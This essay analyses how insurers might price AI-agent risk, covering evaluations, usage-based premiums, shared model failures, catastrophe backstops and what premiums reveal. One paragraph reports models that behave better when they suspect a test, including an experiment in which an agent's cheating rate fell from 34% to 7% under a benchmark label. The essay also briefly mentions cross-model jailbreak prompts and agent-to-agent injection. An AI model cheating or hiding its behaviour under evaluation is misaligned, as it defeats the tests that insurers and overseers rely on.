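Nobody has published evidence that agents with better test scores or safer logs lead to fewer insurance claims. Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will discover which evaluations predict losses during an early, labour-intensive stage of the market. Their proposal resembles AIG's 25% discount for certified customers, which also came before there were any claims to check it against. Trout and colleagues cite fire insurance, where insurers give discounts to communities with better fire services, but fire insurers have long claims records to test those discounts against.

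A test is more useful for pricing when the failure it produces resembles the one that causes the loss. When Underwriters Laboratories overheated a wire, it produced the same fault that burned down buildings. A wrong refund in a test is close to a wrong refund in use, so a performance evaluation should be a fairly good guide to the retailer's direct losses. It is a weaker guide to lawsuits, which also depend on who was harmed and how the company responded.

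The seller of the insurance may also run the tests. Trout and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an insurer that passes a bad agent has to pay the resulting claims. This incentive exists if the insurer keeps most of the risk. A company that earns commission on policies while other insurers pay the claims has more reason to pass an agent, and customers may prefer the seller with the easiest test. Separate evaluators would not earn commission on policies, but they might still compete for customers by being lenient.

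Some agents also behave differently when they think someone is testing them. The British government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In an experiment by peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026), adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%.

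If the retailer's agent were that much better behaved in tests, the true expected loss would be about $49,000 instead of $10,000. The experiment covered one artificial task, and its author calls the work very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic published little on how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. An insurer can reduce the problem by testing with real complaints from the retailer's files, which give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do.

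### More tests and live data

Trout and colleagues recommend repeating performance evaluations and red teaming frequently, for example every quarter, with a full audit once a year. This catches changes to the agent and adds to the sample. But four rounds of 10,000 complaints make 40,000 test tasks a year, almost as many as the 50,000 real ones. If each test task cost 50 cents to run and check, testing would cost $20,000, as much as the whole premium. Automation should lower the cost, as Trout and colleagues expect. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators of the most advanced models say they have much less time for each model, while computing costs are rising sharply. Repeating the tests also won't correct an omission, because if the first test leaves out a type of fraud, the next three probably will too.

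Live data can reveal what the tests missed. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get this data from the companies that supply models and computing power. These suppliers can see which version of a model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, how often the filters block a request, and how often the agent makes payments or alters external systems. Logs may also show whether staff actually approve the actions that require their approval.

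Harmful failures are useful evidence because they are much more common than claims. In the retailer's example, there are 20 failures for every claim. An insurer with 100 such customers would see about 1,000 failures a year but only 50 claims, so chance would affect its estimate of the failure rate much less than its estimate of the claim rate. But the insurer would need customers to record the failures that nobody complained about, and they may not want to share a list of their mistakes with an insurer.

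Usage data also let the insurer charge by the task. At 40 cents per complaint, the retailer would pay $20,000 for 50,000 complaints and $40,000 if its business doubled. If the premium were instead fixed at $20,000, the insurer's expected loss would rise to $20,000 when the business doubled, and the premium would leave nothing for expenses. According to Trout and colleagues, unpublished data from AIUC's partners suggest that usage changes abruptly when a company moves an agent from a trial into regular service, so a forecast made at the start of the year could be far too low.

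Trout and colleagues mention the number of requests to a model and the volume of text it processes as possible units for setting a premium. Suppliers already record both, but neither follows the retailer's risk very closely. If a new model used three times as much text to settle the same complaint, a premium based on text would triple even though the retailer issued no more refunds. The number and value of refunds would be a better measure.

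Xu and colleagues go further and describe a premium index that changes during an episode. In their database example, it would rise almost fourfold when the agent updated the live records. An insurer could use such an index to decide when to demand a review. But using it to set what customers pay has a drawback, because they buy insurance partly to avoid a large, unexpected bill when their agent does something dangerous.

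### Evidence that loses half its value every four months

Insurers will eventually have claims data, but it may come from agents that nobody uses any more. Trout and colleagues cite research showing that the length of task a coding agent can complete by itself doubles about every four months. They conclude that claims data will go out of date quickly, and that an insurer with a large private collection of claims will not keep its advantage for long.

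The effect can be large. Assume that evidence about agents loses half its value every four months. An insurer with a steady number of policies gains one month of fresh experience each month, while everything it already has becomes less relevant. If it collects data forever, the total approaches

4 / ln 2 ≈ 5.8 months of current experience

It reaches 5.0 months after one year and 5.7 after two, so later years add almost nothing. An insurer can hold more evidence only by having more policies in force at once. The table applies this limit to credibility weighting, with K at 500 as in the retailer's first example.

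| Policies in force | Most current experience the insurer can hold | Highest weight on its own record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 policy-years | 9% |
| 1,000 | 481 policy-years | 49% |
| 10,000 | 4,809 policy-years | 91% |

After ten years, an insurer with 100 policies would still base 91% of its estimate on its prior. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to pool their data.

The four-month half-life is an assumption, since the research measures what agents can do and nobody has measured how fast their claims records go out of date. With a half-life of one year, the limit would be about 17 months of experience. Evidence may also stay useful while a customer keeps the same model, then lose much of its value on the day the customer switches. For this reason, Xu and colleagues would reassess the risk after a major upgrade.

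Test results also lose value over time, but an insurer can replace them faster than claims data. Under the same assumption, if it tests every quarter, its latest result always keeps at least 59% of its original value. Logs of old failures can also remain useful, because testers can give the new model a complaint that the old one mishandled.

Some inputs probably stay accurate for much longer than four months. The cost of a wrong refund depends on the retailer's prices, and the share of failures that lead to a claim depends on its customers and the courts. A new model doesn't change either very much. An insurer could therefore take the failure rate from recent tests and use claims to estimate the other inputs. If 1,000 recorded failures led to 50 claims, the insurer of 100 retailers could estimate that share at between about 3.7% and 6.5%, a much narrower range than the 1% to 20% the underwriter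 assumed.

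## How can a price allow for one model failing in many firms at once?

An insurer with 1,000 retailers can estimate ordinary losses better than one with 100, but more of its customers will rely on the same model. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 do, and the developer releases an update that raises the rate of harmful failures from 2 in 10,000 complaints to 2 in 100. At 50,000 complaints a year, each retailer would have about 19 harmful failures in a week. With the claim rate and claim size assumed earlier, that week would cost the insurer about $19,000 per retailer, or $7.7 million in all, which is almost two years of expected losses for those customers. If nobody noticed the fault for a month, it would cost the insurer $33 million.

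In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later because users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues cite the update as a deliberate change that reached every business using the model. An agent that handles refunds could easily become too generous after such an update.

### Outages, shared weaknesses and contagion

An outage is easier to deal with than a bad update because customers notice it immediately. According to Trout and colleagues, most companies that build applications on these models keep a second provider ready. That helps in an outage, but not when an update makes the model give plausible wrong answers, because nothing prompts the company to switch.

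Some weaknesses affect several providers. Attackers may find a prompt that gets past the safeguards of many models, or a flaw in the software that connects agents to their tools. Researchers found one flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Failures can also pass between agents. A malicious instruction hidden in a message could make an agent copy it into messages to other agents, so a supplier's agent could infect the retailer's. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss.

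A court could also make many claims more expensive on the same day by ruling that companies owe more for their agents' mistakes. An insurer can't protect itself from that by choosing customers that use different models.

### How concentrated is the market?

Trout and colleagues write that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Their source, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), is a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that puts the three at 88%. But the 88% is an estimated share of spending, not of deployments. Companies reported how they divided their AI work among models, and the researchers weighted the answers by the scale of each application. One very large customer can therefore count for more than many small ones, but an insurer whose policies all have the same limit needs to know how many customers use each provider. Menlo has also invested in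 Anthropic, which ranked first in the report.

Newer figures measure other things. 方 (2026, *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*) reports data from the payments company Ramp on the share of American businesses that use each provider. Marshall (2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*) reports which platform each of 162 companies mainly used to run its agents.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
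|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of business spending on models, 2025 (Tully and colleagues) | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Share of American businesses using the provider, August 2026 report (方) | 43.5% | 39.7% | not given |
| Share of companies naming it as their main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

The three providers' combined share is only 68% in Marshall's survey. For an insurer, the largest single share usually matters more than the total, because three providers are unlikely to release bad updates in the same week. The largest share is between 33% and 44% on all three measures, although the company that holds it differs between them. One model's share can be smaller than its provider's. In the Ramp data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of the text volume that businesses bought, and Anthropic's Fable 5 for 6%.

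These shares may also change quickly. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the whole market a year earlier.

### Excluding the model's own failures

Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach at present is to exclude losses caused by the underlying model, such as outages, defects and invented facts. The insurer would still pay if the retailer had given its agent bad instructions.

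But the retailer wants insurance largely because the model may make mistakes. Suppose 60% of its $10,000 expected loss comes from the model's own errors. With the exclusion, the expected loss falls to $4,000 and the $20,000 premium should fall to $8,000. The retailer would have to bear the excluded losses, since the model's supplier usually caps its liability at a year's fees.

The exclusion is also hard to apply. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the model or the customer's setup was the more likely cause. For a wrong refund, a claims adjuster could give the same complaint to the model without the retailer's software, then check the retailer's instructions and the records its agent consulted. But a model can answer the same complaint differently each time, so the test may not reproduce the error.

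Suppose the adjuster runs the complaint through the model 100 times with the retailer's instructions and 100 times without them. The model makes the mistake 15 times with the instructions and 5 times without. The instructions account for 10 of the 15 mistakes, so they are the more likely cause and the insurer pays. If the model had made the mistake 8 times without them, the model would be the more likely cause and the retailer would get nothing. But 100 runs can't reliably distinguish a 5% error rate from an 8% one, so whether the insurer pays could depend on chance.

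Sometimes the adjuster can't reproduce the event, because the developer has replaced the model or a web page that misled the agent has changed. Insurers can require customers to keep detailed logs, but Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation. An insurer that spent $15,000 investigating the retailer's average claim of $20,000 would save only $5,000 if it won. Since an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, it might pay for many of the losses it meant to exclude.

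### Limiting the shared loss

An insurer can instead cover shared failures up to a low sublimit. Gen Re's hypothetical portfolio has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and total premiums of $150 million. In one scenario, 4,000 policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with its model so that it adds a hidden way for attackers to enter their systems. If all 4,000 lost the full limit, the insurer would owe $8 billion. A sublimit of $100,000 per policy for such events would reduce this to $400 million.

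That is still 267% of a year's premiums. Ordinary claims add another 33%, bringing the total to 300%, which is about where many reinsurance contracts cap payouts. A reinsurer that had taken half of this business would therefore pay its full share. Without the sublimit, the insurer would have to pay more than $7.8 billion itself.

But a company with a $2 million loss would collect only 5% of it. The company might not know in advance which limit applied, because standard cyber wording can define a widespread event by how many outside computer systems it affects. Gen Re cites a model clause that sets the number at five, though insurers can change it. Two companies with identical losses could therefore receive very different payments, depending on how many outside systems each event affected.

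An insurer can also cap its total exposure to each provider. If it is willing to lose $400 million on one model, it could sell 400 policies with $1 million limits to companies that use that model. The next applicant would have to change models or find another insurer. But the insurer must know which model each customer uses, and Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically. Many customers may not know either, since Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications instead of building them. A customer can also change models during the policy year, or switch to a backup provider that many other customers already use.

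### A loading that doesn't shrink

Better data on each customer can't remove the shared risk, so Xu and colleagues would combine their pricing method with limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support. An insurer that keeps some of this risk has to add a loading for it. A simple version covers two costs: the expected loss, and the return that investors want on the money set aside to pay for the event. If each affected customer could claim L, the event has a yearly chance q, and investors want a return of r, then

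loading per customer = L × (q + r)

This assumes the insurer sets aside enough money to pay every affected customer in full. The number of customers cancels out, because an insurer with twice as many customers must set aside twice as much money. The table uses the 400 retailers and the 5% return from the earlier example.

| Limit for a shared failure | Most the insurer can lose | Loading if the event comes once in 200 years | Loading if it comes once in 20 years |
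|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $20 million | $2,750 | $5,000 |
| $1 million | $400 million | $55,000 | $100,000 |

With a $50,000 sublimit, the loading adds 14% to 25% to the retailer's $20,000 premium, before any extra expenses. With the full $1 million limit, the loading is at least 2.75 times that premium. Few retailers would pay that much, so insurers have a good reason to use sublimits even if they think a shared failure is unlikely.

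The estimated probability differs by a factor of ten between the last two columns, but the loading less than doubles because the cost of capital is the same in both. The size of the loss matters much more, since it multiplies both parts of the loading. An underwriter with limited time should therefore estimate how much each customer could lose before estimating how often the event might happen.

Reinsurance can make capital cheaper, as it does for cyber risk. If it cuts the cost of capital from 5% to 1%, the loading on the $50,000 sublimit falls to between $750 and $3,000. The customer pays less, but the price depends more on the unknown probability.

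### What the catastrophe scenarios contain

Gen Re's $8 billion is the sum of the affected policy limits, not a forecast. Other recent work by reinsurance brokers and modellers describes how AI catastrophes could happen but contains few loss estimates.

Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that current tests measure what models can do, while insurers need to know how models fail and whether they fail together. The broker also thinks that developers who train their models to score well on the same tests may make the models more alike (Rosanes, 2026, in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). If so, an insurer that spreads its customers across several model providers gets less protection than it expects. In another report, the broker warns that one flawed model could cause losses in several industries and countries at once (Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic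 risk from AI model failures*).

In September, CyberCube (2026) announced six families of AI events, including flawed output, attacks on AI systems, physical damage and the failure of a supplier. CyberCube expects one cause to produce claims under several kinds of policy, including cyber, professional and general liability. An insurer that counts only its cyber policies would underestimate its exposure. The announcement gives no loss figures or probabilities.

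Rosanes reports that an outage at a large technology company in November 2025 caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion, and that Munich Re cited it as evidence of the danger of relying on a few providers. CyberCube put the insured loss from a separate Amazon Web Services outage at $38 million to $581 million, according to Business Wire. Insurers can use these figures to check a scenario in which a model stops working. Like the CrowdStrike failure, these outages are poor evidence for a scenario in which a model keeps working and makes bad decisions for a month.

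Trout and colleagues want modellers to estimate the largest probable loss and the loss that would occur once in 100 or 250 years. Modellers can estimate the first if they state their assumptions. To estimate the second, they need to know how often such losses occur, which they don't know for AI and didn't know for cyber.

The largest figure in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is several trillion dollars of lost American output over five years, after a disaster with only about $100 billion in direct damage. Most of that loss would come from companies abandoning AI, investors withdrawing and insurers cancelling cover. This is plausible, since insurers withdrew terrorism cover after 2001. But the figure is weak evidence about agents in particular, because the comparisons behind it include cyber scenarios published in 2014 and 2015.

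### Disasters that insurers can't pay for

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could bear an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They propose several ways to cover larger ones.

One option is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The leading AI developers would insure each other, as nuclear power companies do. If five of them each pledged $2 billion, the mutual could pay $10 billion, far more than the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had. Members would also have a reason to inspect each other and pay for safety research. But a group of five spreads risk poorly. Compared with bearing its own losses, each member would pay a fifth as much per loss but about five times as often, and a weakness shared by all their models could cause losses for every member at once. Competitors may also refuse to show each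 other enough for a useful inspection.

Catastrophe bonds, which some cyber insurers already use, would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. But this cover is expensive, and Trout and colleagues report that the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would also know much less about a model's dangers than its developer does.

A company also can't pay more than it owns. If a developer has $10 billion and causes $100 billion of harm, its victims can't collect the other $90 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wants courts to award larger punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay for the catastrophes they risked. If 100 near misses occur for every catastrophe, courts would have to add $900 million to the damages for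 each near miss to make up the missing $90 billion.

This would make developers pay before a disaster, while they still have the money. But a court would need to know how many near misses occur per catastrophe, and that is about as hard to estimate as the frequency insurers lack. If the number were 1,000, the right penalty for each near miss would be $90 million. Large, unpredictable penalties are also difficult to insure. Trout has instead favoured strict liability, under which victims need not prove negligence, with one company legally responsible for each kind of harm. Insurers would find that easier to price, but it wouldn't recover the missing $90 billion.

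### Would a government backstop subsidise risk?

For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues and CSIS both look to the government. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme modelled on the one for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers pay first, then the industry, then the government.

The objection to a government backstop is that it subsidises dangerous work if it is underpriced. Suppose the government agrees to cover $80 billion of a $100 billion disaster. If the disaster has a 1 in 500 chance each year, a fair charge is $160 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 50, the fair charge is $1.6 billion. Charging the lower price when the higher one is right would subsidise developers by $1.44 billion a year. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the American terrorism insurance programme is a subsidy, and that there is evidence it has encouraged policyholders to take less care.

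Trout and colleagues reply that the government already insures such disasters, because it can't credibly promise to leave the victims without help. Developers now pay nothing for that protection. A formal backstop would let the government charge for it and require security measures, disclosure and private insurance for the first losses. They add that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. As with the insurers' nuclear pools, a profit made without a large accident is weak evidence that the price was right.

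The reply is convincing if the formal backstop covers only what the government would have paid anyway. If it also covers losses that developers or their investors would otherwise have borne, even a scheme with fees could increase the subsidy. Conditions such as keeping logs and passing outside tests help because the government can enforce them without knowing the probability of a disaster. The government could also make developers bear a large first loss. But with or without a backstop, a developer with $10 billion has no more to lose from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Weil wants to use punitive damages to address this problem.

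## What does a premium reveal about how safe something is?

An insurer that underestimates a danger loses money, so it has a reason to be accurate that a product reviewer lacks. Suppose the retailer pays $20,000 a year to insure its refund agent, and another shop pays the same insurer $60,000 a year for identical cover on an agent that handles as many complaints. An outsider who knew both prices would have some reason to think the second agent is more dangerous, even without seeing a test result or an activity log.

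Prices can also combine knowledge that no single person has. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument about markets in 1945, and the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz suggested in 2008 that insurance prices could rank companies by their risk of being sued. Woods and colleagues drew on both ideas when they estimated cyber losses from premiums. They compare their method with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, the traders together put the chance of the event at roughly 30%.

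In a prediction market, traders can profit by selling contracts they think are overpriced and buying those they think are underpriced. In insurance, competition mostly corrects prices that are too high. A rival can undercut a policy it thinks is overpriced, but if it thinks the policy is underpriced, it can only decline to compete. Prices that are too low can therefore last until the claims arrive, as they did in cyber insurance before ransomware spread.

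### What is in the price?

The retailer's $20,000 premium consists of $10,000 in expected losses, a $3,000 risk loading and $7,000 for expenses and profit. An outsider sees only the total, which could have come from very different estimates of the risk.

| How the insurer arrived at $20,000 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| It charged five times the usual price because it was very unsure of the risk | $2,600 |
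| It used the loadings in the retailer's example | $10,000 |
| It gave up its risk loading and profit to win the customer | $15,000 |
| It accepted a $5,000 loss to gain market share | $20,000 |

Actuaries asked for the fivefold charge in the survey on uncertain risks described earlier. The customer pays the same in every case in the table, although the highest expected loss is almost eight times the lowest.

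The cost of capital can also mislead an outsider. In the earlier example with one shared failure every 200 years, covering it up to $50,000 added $2,750 to each premium, but only $250 was expected loss. A retailer might avoid much of the other $2,500 by choosing a model that few others use, even if that model made more mistakes.

### What the next million costs

An outsider can learn more from an insurer's prices for several limits than from a single price. In Hartford Steam Boiler's manual, a retailer's premium was $4,964 for $1 million of cover for responding to data breaches. Raising the limit to $2 million added 13.2%, or $655. If 65% of that goes to claims, the insurer expects to pay $426 a year for the second million. That is equivalent to a chance of about 0.04% a year, or once in 2,350 years, of paying the full second million.

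Strictly, this is an average over the slice of cover. The implied chance of a loss that just reaches the second million is at least 0.04%, and the chance of one that uses it all up is at most 0.04%. The same calculation works for the manual's other limits:

| Slice of cover above the $25,000 deductible | Added premium | Expected payment | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | $4,016 | $2,610 | 0.522% |
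| $500,000 to $1 million | $948 | $616 | 0.123% |
| $1 million to $2 million | $655 | $426 | 0.043% |
| $2 million to $3 million | $561 | $365 | 0.036% |

The implied chance falls by about two-thirds from the second slice to the third, but by only 14% from the third to the fourth. Real losses might follow this pattern, but more likely Hartford Steam Boiler added a larger loading for higher limits or chose the factors by judgement. Either would make 65% the wrong share to use for every slice.

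### One curve from 6,828 prices

Woods and colleagues found 131 suitable filings in California and kept 26 whose rate schedules they could use. For each one, they calculated what a retailer with $50 million in revenue would pay for every combination of limit and deductible on offer, which gave 6,828 prices in total. A filing with 8 deductibles and 15 limits, for example, gave 120 prices.

Woods and colleagues then looked for a loss distribution, a curve that gives the chance of a loss of each size, to explain each set of prices. A computer picked a curve and calculated what each policy would pay out on average if the curve were right. It compared these payouts with the filed prices, adjusted the curve and repeated the process to minimize the average percentage error. The researchers tried six families of curve, kept the best one for each filing, and averaged the 26 results.

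They called the average the County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution, after the fair where the statistician Francis Galton pooled visitors' guesses of an ox's weight. It gives the retailer a 2.3% chance each year of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. This estimate is probably too high, because the method treats the whole premium as expected claims. If insurers pay out only 65% of each premium in claims, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

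Base prices for cyber liability cover in the filings ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, with an average of $7,211. Some of this 18-fold range reflects differences in cover and in date, since the filings run from 2008 to 2018, and one insurer cut its price by more than 40% after nine years. But insurers also seem to have disagreed about how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. One family of curves fitted the prices best for 16 filings, and four other families fitted best for the remaining ten. Even the family that fitted best overall missed the filed prices by 22% on average.

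Copied prices make the average less reliable, and Woods and colleagues warn that close professional networks may also have led insurers to make the same mistakes.

### Is $428,000 the cost of one incident?

The study's best-known result is that the retailer's expected cyber liability loss is $428,000. Woods and colleagues state that this is not an average over incidents. They multiplied each possible loss by its chance of happening in a year and added up the results. But the figure looks like the average cost of a single incident, because no insurer would charge $7,211 for a risk that cost it $428,000 a year. At their incident rate of 4.7% a year, an annual loss of $428,000 would also mean about $9 million per incident, for a company with revenue of $50 million.

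The figure is so high because it includes losses far beyond any limit the retailer would buy. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion account for 54% of it, and almost all of that comes from the curve for one filing. That curve's published probabilities for losses up to $10 billion add up to only 64%, which leaves a 36% chance each year that the retailer loses more than $10 billion. If that were right, a $1 million policy would cost the insurer over $350,000 a year on average, so the computer must have failed to fit this filing properly.

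The filing offered limits of at most $5 million, so its prices did nothing to rule out an absurd curve above that amount.

The average distribution gives much more plausible results within ordinary policy limits. Leaving out losses above $10 billion, counting those below $10,000 as zero and capping the rest at $1 million gives an expected loss of about $14,000 a year, which is within the range of the filed prices. An outsider can use premiums to estimate losses up to the policy limit, but has to guess at losses above it.

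### The same premium, twelve times the claims

Even within the policy limit, the ratio of claims to premiums can change greatly over time. AIG's cyber business had a reported loss ratio of 11% around 2000 and 130.6% in 2021, according to Woods and Wolff. Each $10,000 of premium therefore corresponded to $1,100 of claims around 2000 and $13,060 in 2021. An outsider who assumed a loss ratio of 65% would have estimated $6,500 both times, about six times the actual claims around 2000 and half the actual claims in 2021.

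This comparison somewhat exaggerates how badly AIG judged the risk, because a loss ratio measures actual claims, not the claims the insurer expected. From 2018 to 2022, AIG's claims came to roughly 73% of its premiums, much closer to the assumed 65%. But an outsider who waited five years for that figure could have judged the risk from the claims themselves, and would have had less need of the premium.

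### What directors' premiums predicted

The best evidence that premiums can carry information comes from directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers. Canada required listed companies to disclose their premiums, so researchers could compare them with how each company was run.

*The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (Core, 2000) studied 110 Canadian companies. Premiums were higher where insiders controlled more of the votes but owned less of the shares, where fewer directors came from outside, and where the chief executive had appointed more of those outsiders. A company whose governance was one standard deviation weaker than average paid about 32% more than an otherwise similar company. The difference was about 23% for the same coverage limit, and the rest arose because weakly governed companies bought more cover.

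The 32% is probably somewhat too high because Core weighted each feature in the governance score by its relation to premiums in the same sample, which tends to overstate how well the score explains premiums. A separate check is more convincing, as it found that companies that paid more for insurance than their business risk and limit could explain also tended to overpay their chief executives. Still, Core took the governance features from public documents, so an investor could have learned much the same by reading them.

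Companies newly listed on a stock exchange provide a harder test, because investors know little about them. Boyer and Stern (2014), in *D&O insurance and IPO performance*, found that insurers charged more per dollar of cover to companies whose shares later did badly and moved more sharply in their first year. An earlier working paper on the same question, Boyer's *Insurer Information, Insiders and Initial Public Offering* (2012), covers 180 Canadian listings and gives the insurance price for 103 of them. The highest price per dollar of cover was almost 40 times the lowest.

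In Boyer's data, the insurance price stopped predicting returns after the first year. Companies usually disclosed the price at about that time. Boyer infers that investors had by then learned what the insurers knew, which would mean that a premium is most useful before it is disclosed.

The amount of insurance a company buys can also be informative. In *Managerial opportunism?*, Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002) found that, among 72 American listings, companies with more cover had poorer share returns over the next three years. Managers who expected trouble may have bought more cover. Lawsuits are closer than share prices to what these policies pay for, and *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance* reports that companies with higher premiums were more likely to be sued.

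### How underwriters got their information

For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed 41 people in this business and found that underwriters looked well beyond public documents. One underwriter asked a company's finance chief whether it had ever polluted an aquifer. "It was a small aquifer," the finance chief replied, then explained why the law was ridiculous. The underwriter concluded it was a bad company to insure. An investor reading the annual report would probably never have learned of this conversation.

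Insurers were much less orderly in turning such a meeting into a price. They began with a formula based on a company's market value and often its industry and share volatility. Underwriters then used their judgement to add or subtract as much as 40%, and checked the result against competitors' prices. The actuaries doubted that underwriters weighed the same facts consistently. One broker said that a certain insurer, if it had missed its sales target, would give a risky company a very good deal at the end of the month.

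Baker and Griffith also found that insurers didn't use the rate plans they had filed with regulators to set these premiums. A senior underwriter said the firm's real formula was very different from the filed one, because the firm didn't want competitors to see the real one. Cyber insurers may have kept closer to their filings, but the possibility of such a gap is a serious concern for any method that infers losses from filed prices.

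Verstein (2022), however, argues in *Changing Guards* that these insurers ignore even the worst governance because they can recover their losses from the same customer in later years. Suppose an insurer pays a $1 million claim and then adds $100,000 to the customer's premium for ten years. Part of the premium would then repay the old claim, so a company that had since replaced its managers would still look dangerous.

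Verstein's argument and the Canadian evidence can both be true if insurers distinguish between companies but charge the worst ones too little. They are hard to reconcile if Verstein means that insurers price every company alike. Settlements give insurers a reason to undercharge the worst companies. Baker and Griffith note that almost all shareholder suits settle for no more than the available insurance, which narrows the gap between what a bad company and a terrible one cost the insurer. Premiums can therefore rank companies correctly but understate the differences in risk between them.

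### What an agent's premium leaves out

A premium for an AI agent covers only the losses that someone can claim under the policy. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of $15 each, customers lose $150,000, but few would go to court over $15. A customer who spends an hour arguing with the agent usually can't recover anything for the lost time. An agent that refuses too many refunds could therefore be cheaper to insure than one that grants too many, even though it harms customers more.

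A premium also doesn't reflect losses above the policy's limit. Suppose one agent's frequent small mistakes cost its insurer an average of $10,000 a year and do no other harm. Another agent's small mistakes cost its insurer $5,000 a year, but it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. With a $1 million limit, that potential disaster adds only $100 a year to the insurer's expected loss, compared with $100,000 if there were no limit.

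| | Expected insured loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with frequent small mistakes | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent with a rare $1 billion disaster | $5,100 | $105,000 |

An outsider comparing premiums would conclude that the second agent was about twice as safe as the first, even though its expected harm is more than ten times as large. For the most capable AI systems, where people worry mainly about rare disasters, this mismatch is a greater weakness than any noise in the price.

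A startup with $2 million in assets has little reason to buy $50 million of cover, even if its agent could do that much harm, unless a customer or the law requires it. Its premium may therefore be low because it has few assets and buys little cover, not because its agent is safe.

The market for AI cover is also too small and secretive for its prices to combine scattered knowledge in the way Hayek described. None of the sellers discussed earlier has published its premiums. If only one or two insurers will quote for an agent, the price reflects little beyond what their own underwriters and testers know. By contrast, nearly all American public companies buy directors' insurance, and its underwriters can compare many similar firms.

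### Price levels, price differences and terms

The level of a premium is the hardest part to interpret because it depends on the insurer's costs, its caution and the state of the market. Baker and Griffith therefore recommend comparing only companies that bought insurance at about the same time. Comparing prices from a single insurer is better still, because many of the loadings are the same.

If the retailer's insurer quotes $20,000 for one agent and $30,000 for another, with the same tasks, limit and terms, it probably expects about 50% more losses from the second. If $5,000 of each premium covers fixed costs, the implied difference is about 67%. The ranking of the two agents is more reliable than either percentage, but it still depends on how good the insurer's tests are, and an insurer can consistently apply a discount that is wrong.

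Price differences can also change for commercial reasons. Woodruff Sawyer's *Mature Public Companies vs. IPO Companies* reports that newly listed companies used to pay much more for directors' insurance than companies that had been public for over five years. The gap closed in early 2024 after premiums for new listings fell steeply. Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, describes a fall in prices, not in risk, although the few companies that listed in those years may have been safer than earlier ones. An outsider who saw only the premiums could easily mistake the lower prices for lower risk.

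The terms of a policy can show what worried the underwriter. If the retailer's insurer will cover the agent only when staff approve refunds above $500, it probably thinks large refunds are the main danger. An exclusion that an insurer puts in every policy gives no such clue about a particular agent, because the best and worst agents get the same wording. The insurer may have added it because it expects large losses, can't estimate them, or fears they will hit many customers at once.

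An outsider can't interpret a premium without knowing the policy's terms. In the earlier example, excluding the model's own errors from coverage cut the retailer's premium from $20,000 to $8,000. The agent was as safe as before, but anyone who saw only the premium would have thought its risk had fallen by 60%.

### What would insurers have to disclose?

Griffith (2005), in *Uncovering a Gatekeeper*, proposed that American securities regulators make companies disclose who insures their directors, and the premium, limit and deductible for each type of cover. Companies have little incentive to volunteer these details. Luo and Krivogorsky (2017), in *The materiality of directors' and officers' insurance information*, argue that the information already meets the regulators' criteria for disclosure.

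The same list would be a start for AI agents, but readers would also need to know what the agent does. A $40,000 premium is high for an agent that handles 50,000 complaints a year and low for one that handles a million. The disclosure should include the number and value of the agent's tasks, the model version, its permissions and any exclusions or sublimits. It should also include the date, because both the agent and the insurance market can change within months.

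Insurers could also publish their quotes for more than one limit. If the retailer's insurer charged $20,000 for $1 million of cover and $21,000 for $2 million, and expected to spend half of the extra $1,000 on claims, its estimate of the chance of a loss in the second million would be about 0.05% a year. This estimate would be much better if insurers separated the charge for capital from the expected loss. They would probably resist, since competitors could use the figures to undercut them.

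Publishing exact limits also puts customers at risk, because ransomware gangs and lawyers could match their demands to the limit. A regulator could collect the exact figures and publish only the price per $1,000 of cover and a range for the limit.

Outsiders would also need to see claims to learn whether premiums reflect risk. Baker and Griffith later proposed in a book that companies disclose their settlements and how much of each one insurance paid, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability insurance. For agents, an insurer could report claims separately for customers with low and high premiums. In the retailer's example, a $20,000 premium corresponded to one claim every two years, so customers who pay $40,000 should have about one claim a year if their claims are the same size.

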